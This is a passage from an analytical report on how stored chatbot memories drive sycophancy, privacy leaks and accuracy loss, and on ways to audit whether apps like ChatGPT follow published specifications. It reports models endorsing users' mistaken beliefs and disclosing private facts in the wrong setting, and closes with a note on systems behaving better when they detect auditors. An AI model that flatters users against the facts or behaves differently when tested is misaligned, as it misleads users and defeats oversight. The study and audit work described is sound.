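| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 99.0% | 5.0% |

No model did best on every measure. GPT-5.2 had the fewest harmful failures but did not make full use of relevant memories in almost a quarter of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used them but also often endorsed the user's beliefs. A company could make either model look excellent by reporting only the measure on which it did well.

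Even the single-answer rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. For leakage, this second step raised failure rates by an average of 15 points. The rates also depend on scoring by another language model. In about 78% of the cases checked, it agreed with a human on whether an answer had failed. When it reported leakage, the human disagreed about a third of the time.

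The controls give better evidence that memory caused the failures. Without memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average, so some failures came from the models' general agreeableness or from the scoring. When the researchers gave models memories from a different case, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The content of the memories therefore mattered, whereas in the MIT and Penn State study even unrelated text had an effect.

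### Private facts in the wrong setting

An accurate memory can still do harm if the model passes it to the wrong person. If the subscriber with headaches asks ChatGPT to write her letters, her blood-pressure tablets belong in one to her pharmacist but not in one to her landlord about a broken heater.

Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories to test this. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each invented user has roughly 100 or more stored attributes about matters such as health, money and relationships, and the model has to complete tasks such as applying for a loan. Labels specify whether sharing each attribute is appropriate for each task, so the same medical fact can be correct to include in one message and a violation in another.

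*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models had violation rates of up to 69% for individual attributes, though this maximum should not be read as typical. The problem may also grow when a company trains a model to be more helpful. *Privacy Collapse* describes how such training could lead a model to disclose details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An update meant to improve memory could therefore make privacy worse without changing what the software stores.

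### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to send the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried one filter that kept only memories similar in meaning to the question, and another that used a second language model to choose the relevant ones. The table shows average failure rates across five models.

| Method | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
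| All memories supplied | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
| Strict similarity filter | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Second model chooses | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict filter prevented most of the harm but also removed nearly all the benefit. In the restaurant example, "Is the Harbour Grill a good choice?" has little in common with "allergic to nuts", so a filter based on similarity could easily discard the fact that matters most. The second model kept more useful memories but did little to reduce sycophancy. A belief about hygiene is relevant to a question about a restaurant, so a filter that checks only relevance will let it through.

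Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write a prompt that told models to use relevant memories but never to treat a user's opinions as established facts. This prompt balanced using memories with avoiding sycophancy better than an instruction to ignore memories by default. However, most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic.

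Zhao and colleagues used a second model to filter out misleading preferences before they reached the first model. On FinanceBench, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67%, about halfway back to its original 87%. The filter requires an extra model call and has to recognize which technical preferences are misleading. They also tried training a model on examples with misleading preferences, but it still lost accuracy when given new ones.

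Changing what the software saves may be a better approach, because it corrects the mistake before it can affect later conversations. Bensal and colleagues report that including the assistant's replies in the extraction, or summarizing the whole conversation, substantially reduced sycophancy without worsening factual recall. Storing more of each conversation would presumably use more computing, and it could conflict with the aim of keeping less personal information about users.

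### How closely the experiments resemble ChatGPT and Gemini

None of these experiments tested the built-in memory of ChatGPT or Gemini. Jain and colleagues could not, because companies do not offer it through the API. They built their profiles with a prompt that asked for personality traits, whereas ChatGPT also keeps practical facts and can draw on past chats. A trait such as "confident and independent" may make a model more likely to take the user's side than a practical fact, such as that they own a bicycle.

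PersistBench resembles ChatGPT more closely in one respect, because its system prompt imitates a circulating copy of ChatGPT's. Replacing it with prompts in the style of Claude or Gemini did not consistently change the results. However, the benchmark normally gives the model every memory at once, while OpenAI describes a system that selects earlier context when it seems useful. Selection could prevent some of the leakage, but the filter experiments suggest that it would reduce sycophancy less.

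The results for Mem0, MemOS and Zep are even harder to transfer to other memory systems. GPT-5.2's switching rate on the same moral questions ranged from 18% to 41% across the three, so a fourth system could fall well outside that range. OpenAI's background process might preserve corrections that Mem0 lost, but it might also combine several passing remarks into a firm belief that the user never held.

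The newest OpenAI model in these experiments was GPT-5.2, but paying ChatGPT users had GPT-6.2 by December 2026. Current users may be better protected than the averages suggest, because GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase in agreement when given students' profiles and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of harmful failure in PersistBench. But GPT-5.2 lost 38 points on financial questions when the prompt contained misleading preferences.

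The experiments show that stored text can cause these failures in models that consumer apps have used. They can't measure how often the failures happen in a particular app, because that also depends on how often the app saves a mistaken belief, selects it for a later question and presents it to the model as something to act on.

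## Testing whether the delivered chatbot follows its published specification

In controlled experiments, a saved belief can make a model repeat a user's mistake. An app that did the same might or might not break its developer's published rules, depending on what those rules cover and whether they apply to the model, to average behaviour or to the behaviour each user receives.

### What the published specifications cover

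OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) covers "the models that power OpenAI's products", including the API. That wording includes fast models, reasoning models and mini fallbacks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as other layers that matter.

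This boundary was less clear in the 2025 edition, which defined the assistant as the entity that a user or developer interacts with. It used "assistant" and "model" almost interchangeably, although several models can act as the assistant in one ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notes, the new edition refers to the model as "GPT" and adds guidance on memory and personalization.

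Such a document is hard to apply to a router, because the 2025 rules govern a participant in a conversation and a router writes no messages. Sending a hard question to the weaker model probably doesn't break a rule, even if the reply does.

In the 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI pledged that personalization in its consumer products, including ChatGPT, should never override any principle above the "guideline" level. The Spec ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Hints, including the user's history, can override guidelines such as those on tone, but only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. If ChatGPT remembers that someone thinks expensive restaurants are always hygienic, it may change its tone, but it shouldn't leave out a bad hygiene report. In experiments, stored beliefs made models less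 accurate, and the same effect in ChatGPT would break this pledge.

The pledge is weaker for people who use ChatGPT through an employer. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require administrators of organizations' subscriptions to follow these principles. The ChatGPT accounts in the Stanford audit were on an Enterprise plan, so the weaker pledge applied to them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers "mainline, general-access" Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that some models trained for specialized uses don't fully fit it. OpenAI also has specialized models, such as GPT-6 Rosalind Research for approved life-science customers, but its 2025 statement of scope made no similar exception. Anthropic's constitution lets companies that build on Claude restrict or extend its default behaviour, and lets users adjust it within the limits those companies set. Companies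 cannot remove certain protections, such as directing users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

Anthropic says Claude may decline to reveal which model a product runs on but should not deny being Claude. OpenAI promised in its release notes that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Neither commitment requires the app to announce a model switch that the user hasn't asked about.

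A tester also has to choose which edition of the Spec to test against. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and again in August and October 2026, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A model released in September can therefore break a rule that OpenAI added in October, which is a different kind of failure from breaking a rule it was trained on.

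### Three meanings of conformity

A company that claims its chatbot follows its specification could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model conformity | Each model follows the rules under test conditions | A score for each model on a fixed set of prompts |
| Average conformity | Across all traffic, replies break the rules no more often than a stated rate | A random sample of real replies |
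| Group conformity | That rate holds for each user, or for each identifiable group | Separate rates by plan, age setting, language, use of memory and so on |

OpenAI's most direct public evidence is about whether its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. In one conversation, the developer has limited the model to one haiku per reply and the user asks for three, so only a reply with one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passed if the median grade was 6 or 7.

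| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

If the prompts were a random sample of possible tests, a score of 87% would have a margin of error of almost 3 points either way. The ranking of the two newest models could therefore be due to chance. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, which may have raised its score, although the researchers checked the rubrics against human-labelled replies.

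Guo and Wolfe warn that the scores are not weighted by the importance of each rule or by how often such situations arise. A score of 87% therefore doesn't mean that 13% of ChatGPT's replies break the Spec. Most of the prompts are simple everyday requests, and they plan to add more tool use, longer conversations and adversarial prompts. Even perfect scores for each model would not show how well ChatGPT's replies follow the Spec on average if memory or the app's own instructions changed them. With imperfect scores, an analyst would also need to know which messages the router sends to which model.

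Group conformity is the most demanding claim. If *v* is the violation rate in a group *g* and *w* that group's share of all messages, the overall rate is

$$V = \sum_{g} w_g\, v_g \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_g \le \frac{V}{w_g}$$

If a chatbot breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of its replies to each group of users, its average rate across all users must also be below 1%. But if the average is 1%, the rate could still be as high as 20% for a group that sends 5% of the messages, or 100% for a group that sends 1%.

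### One per cent for everyone, or 20% for a few

If 1% of ChatGPT's replies break a certain rule, every user might face a 1% risk with each message, or 5% of users might face a 20% risk while the rest face none. Both cases give the same average if all users send the same number of messages.

Whether new test accounts can reveal the second pattern depends on what sets the 5% apart. If the cause is something in the app's memory of those users, a new account will never have it. A researcher could send 10,000 messages from new accounts, find no violations and conclude that the app follows the rule. That conclusion would be sound if all users faced the same risk, because even 500 messages would then have a more than 99% chance of including a violation.

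The cause might instead be an undisclosed test group to which the company assigns accounts at random. New accounts can be assigned to such a group, and testing more accounts is much more likely to reveal it than sending more messages from the same ones. If 5% of accounts are in the group, the chance that *n* accounts all miss it is 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance is 77% for five accounts, the number that Wang and colleagues created for ChatGPT. A researcher needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account.

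Real users' accounts can separate the two patterns. If 100 randomly chosen users each provide 20 relevant replies, the expected results are as follows.

| | Same 1% risk for everyone | 20% risk for 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 2,000 replies | 20 | 20 |
| Users with at least one violation | About 18 | About 5 |
| Violations per affected user | About 1 | About 4 |

It is much harder to prove that the chatbot follows its specification for one person. To show with 95% confidence that a person's violation rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 relevant replies from that account with no violations. Few people ask 300 questions to which a particular rule applies. Auditors will therefore usually have to test groups of users, and they can miss a problem if they don't think of the right group in advance.

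An October 2026 update shows how behaviour can differ between groups of users under one model name. On the day it revised the Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot, the change applied to Free and Go users and to people who had not signed in. On Plus and Pro, it applied only to the model that takes over after a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. Subscribers might therefore have received more flattery before they reached the limit than after it. OpenAI's note gives no rates of flattery, so the main model may already have been less flattering. A single sycophancy score for "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" would have hidden any difference.

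### Does variation mean the rules are broken?

A chatbot can treat users differently and still follow its published specification, because there can be more than one way to comply with a rule. A doctor, for example, can explain a diagnosis differently to a child and to a nurse and be honest with both.

Some rules also require the chatbot to treat users differently. In its principles for teenagers, OpenAI commits to putting their safety first, even when that may conflict with other goals, and to treating them neither with condescension nor as adults. ChatGPT would break the Spec if it joined in the same violent roleplay with a 14-year-old as with an adult.

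This reply covers only differences that a rule allows. OpenAI or an auditor could test it by changing one stored fact at a time and having graders judge the chatbot's answers against the Spec. The graders should see the user's profile only when the rule depends on it, as the rules for teenagers do. If memory changes the tone but not the violation rate, personalization has stayed within the guidelines. If a saved belief makes more answers false, the Spec does not allow this unless the user explicitly asked for that point of view.

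Nick Turley defended safety routing in 2025 by arguing that switching models can raise conformity to the specification. Guo and Wolfe's scores give this some support, since a message moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking went to a model that scored 17 points higher on their prompts. However, the gap between fast and reasoning models fell from 7 points with GPT-5 to 3 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, so such a switch may now achieve less. Guo and Wolfe's prompts are also mostly everyday ones, while safety routing handles conversations about distress.

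A direct test would compare the replies to flagged messages with those the user's chosen model would have given. OpenAI would have trouble defending a trial that randomly left people in crisis with the worse model. It could instead replay old messages through both models, with users' consent, and grade the replies. The sample should include messages the detector flagged by mistake, which could be most of the flagged messages, and sensitive messages it missed. OpenAI could then report whether routing reduced violations overall and whether it made any group worse off.

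A chatbot can therefore behave differently across accounts and still follow its specification. This variation weakens the evidence, because researchers can infer less about other accounts from a good result on one.

### What each audit method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test accounts | Differences between the default app and the API | No history; usage limits and terms of service |
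| Long-lived test accounts | Effects of memory, usage limits and updates | Months of work; invented histories |
| Donated conversations | What real people received, and whether failures cluster | Consent, other people's privacy, unrepresentative donors |
| Asking the chatbot which model it is | The name that the product reports | Cannot confirm the checkpoint |
| Statistical identity tests | Whether two sets of replies come from different sources | Many samples; no explanation of the cause |
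| Provider logs | The model used and the rate of flagged replies, by group | Only the company holds them |
| Researcher endpoints that reproduce the app | The effect of each layer | The company has to build them and keep them faithful |

Fresh accounts are the easiest to control, but they take a lot of work. The research assistants in the Princeton study had to paste 560 messages by hand. The Stanford team automated this step and released its software, which others can use to monitor chatbots continuously. The software paused for two hours whenever it hit a usage limit, partly to avoid setting off the companies' bot detection. Researchers who use such a tool risk losing their accounts for breaking the terms of service.

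Researchers could use a long-lived account to test how a belief saved in memory affects the chatbot's replies after three months. They have to invent a plausible life for the imaginary user, because an account that asks only test questions will accumulate memories about tests. The model can also change during the test. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, for example, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Running two accounts with the same scripted history, one with memory on and one with it off, would help separate the effect of memory from that of an update.

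Donated conversations avoid the problem of invented histories and can show whether failures cluster in a few accounts. But a donor cannot consent for the colleague or sister they wrote about. People may also be less willing to donate embarrassing or distressing conversations, which matter most for testing some rules. Donated text can show that a reply broke a rule, but usually not whether the same model would have broken it without its stored memory of the donor.

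A language model can't inspect its own weights, so it can reliably give its correct name only if the software supplies it. Asking the chatbot which model it is is therefore an easy way to test whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to name the active model, but the answer can't show whether two checkpoints share that name.

#### Statistical tests of model identity

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more rigorous check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They send the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of a model and to the service being tested. They then measure how much the two sets of replies differ and compare that with the difference expected if both came from the same model. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

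The method worked well for Llama because anyone can download a trusted copy, but nobody outside OpenAI has the weights behind ChatGPT. A researcher can compare the app with the API, but the app's system prompt would probably make the replies differ even if both used the same checkpoint. Comparing the app with itself, between two accounts or from one week to the next, would be more useful, though the researcher still couldn't tell what caused any difference.

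Routing makes detection harder. Suppose a product sends most messages to a model with reply distribution *P* and a share π to another model with distribution *Q*. For the kind of distance that Gao and colleagues use, the gap between *P* and the mixture is

$$D\big(P,\,(1-\pi)P + \pi Q\big) = \pi\, D(P, Q)$$

If the router diverts 5% of replies at random, the gap is a twentieth of what it would be if every reply were diverted. The number of replies needed to detect the gap grows roughly with the inverse square of the share diverted, so the test needs about 400 times as many. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests relying on text alone were weak at detecting this kind of random substitution. If routing depends on the topic, a researcher can improve the test by focusing on prompts likely to trigger a diversion.

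#### Logs and endpoints

The company could use its own logs to measure average and group conformity much more directly. Less than a week after releasing a version of o4-mini in 2025, OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. An outside team with a few test accounts would probably have missed an increase that small or recent. However, flagged content is not necessarily a violation, and a monitoring system can miss kinds of failure it was not designed to detect.

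The closest thing to an official endpoint for testing the app is chat-latest, which OpenAI moved to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026. It does not cover Free and Go users, and it provides a model without the app's router, memory or instructions. Because OpenAI keeps changing the snapshot, another team may not be able to repeat a test a month later. Earlier endpoints of this type did not reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour when Kirgis and colleagues tested them.

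### Proposals for better access

Pu and colleagues want regulators to require any company offering a health chatbot to the public to give researchers an API that reproduces what consumers use. They argue that researchers can't solve the problem themselves, and that without such a rule only the companies could assess their products. To investigate a case such as Scott Winters's, a researcher would need to supply a realistic user history, vary one part of it and record which model and tools produced each reply.

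The proposal covers only health products, but its argument applies to any rule that memory or routing could affect. Wang and colleagues take up a broader criticism from Neumann and Singh (2025) that audits usually examine either the model or the finished application and neglect the "missing middle" between them, including system prompts, retrieval and memory. An endpoint that let researchers switch these layers on and off would show which one caused a failure.

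*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) focuses on auditors rather than open research access. It proposes that independent organizations use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand attempts at deception. An auditor with this access could calculate violation rates by plan or age setting without publishing anyone's messages.

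Researchers can use an endpoint to test how the chatbot would behave with an imaginary user who has a particular history. To find out how many real users have such a history, someone has to examine the company's logs.

Companies could also disclose more without giving anyone new access. OpenAI could publish monthly figures for the share of messages that each checkpoint handled on each plan, the share that safety routing sent to a different model, and the violation rate in a random sample. Outsiders could use these figures to calculate a rough average violation rate. They would still have to trust the company's sampling and grading, which an auditor could check.

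### What European law provides

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU, under a detailed procedure that took effect in October 2025. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The usual threshold for designation is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but exceeding the threshold does not give researchers this right until the Commission designates the service.

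A designation limited to search might let researchers request data about which sources ChatGPT cites, but it might not cover conversations in which ChatGPT uses memory and never searches. The Act also gives researchers access to data rather than an endpoint where they can run their own experiments. Regulators have wider powers and can require designated services to explain how their algorithms work, which could include a router.

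The EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models. The office can request access through an API or other technical means and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as with ChatGPT, the office can also supervise the system. The Act gives researchers no general right to run such tests.

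These powers concern compliance with the law and risks to the public. Neither act makes the Model Spec a legal standard, so a breach of an OpenAI rule matters to a regulator only if it also bears on a legal duty. The AI Act requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to name the model that produced a reply.

### Objections to opening the product

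Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing logs. Chat histories contain medical and family details, and removing names may not hide a person whose story is unusual. Companies could let auditors run approved analyses inside a secure system and take away only totals for large groups, but those totals can hide a failure that affects a few people. An endpoint raises fewer privacy problems because researchers can test it with invented profiles, though these will be less realistic than real histories.

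There is also a security risk. Someone who knew exactly what triggers safety routing could word a dangerous request to avoid it, and an endpoint that allowed thousands of tests would help them identify those triggers. This is a good reason to vet researchers, limit their queries and delay publication of some details. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the model that produced a reply, since Anthropic already displays that name when Claude switches models.

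Reproducing the app would cost more than offering a plain model. A company would have to maintain a copy of its memory system, router and tools, and update it whenever the app changed. Small developers might struggle with this. OpenAI already runs these components for hundreds of millions of people, so its extra costs would come mainly from isolating test accounts and keeping old versions available. A rule could apply only to products above a certain size and require companies to keep each version for a few months.

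A company might also game the tests. It could train its models on published prompts, or recognize researchers' traffic and treat it more carefully, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors could reduce the first problem by keeping prompts secret. To detect the second, they could send the same questions through the endpoint and through ordinary accounts unknown to the company, and compare the replies with an identity test. They would need permission to keep those accounts undisclosed, since a company that could identify every test account could prepare for them too.
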